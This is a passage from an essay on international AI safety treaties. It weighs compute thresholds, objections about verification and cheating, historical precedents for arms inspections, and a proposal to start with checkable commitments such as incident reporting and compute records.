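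Supporters disagree about how much a treaty should cover. Scholefield and colleagues found proposals with thresholds from 10²¹ to 10²⁵ operations, a ten-thousandfold range. *What Would it Take to Stop the Development of Superintelligence?* (Scher, 2025) goes further and presents a possible treaty to pause AI development altogether.

McBride and Thierer (2025), in *The Trouble With AI Safety Treaties*, argue that the United States should talk to other countries but accept no formal limits. They say that governments cannot agree on what "safe" means, and that checking compliance would require deep access to models and code that no competitor would grant. They expect authoritarian states to cheat, use American restraint to catch up and weaken international norms from within. *Local Detours on A Narrow Path*, a critique of one treaty plan, says the plan would probably struggle in China because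 it misjudges how a one-party system works.

The Soviet weapons programme supports the warning about cheating, but the treaty that Moscow violated had no inspectors. The same government let Americans into its missile plants when arms treaties provided for inspections. The objection about access is stronger. OpenAI and Anthropic have since agreed to admit outside evaluators, but it is hard to imagine either country letting the other's officials examine its best models. Missile inspectors could count weapons without learning how to build them. The dispute is largely about whether AI has something similar to count, and computing records are the best candidate so far.

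Both sides sometimes overstate what a binding treaty does. Canada left Kyoto in 2011 when it was far from meeting its target, and most treaties allow a party to leave after giving notice. A treaty mainly requires a party to give formal warning and decide publicly before it leaves, which is still more than the Seoul signatories had to do. The drawback is that treaties take longer, and a seven-year delay is very long in AI.

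Governments could therefore bind themselves first to what they can already check, such as reporting incidents, keeping computing records and letting evaluators publish. Release thresholds could go in an annex that members revise by vote as testing improves. McBride and Thierer's objections would have less force against such a treaty, because the United States would not have to hold back any models and would learn more about what its rivals are doing.
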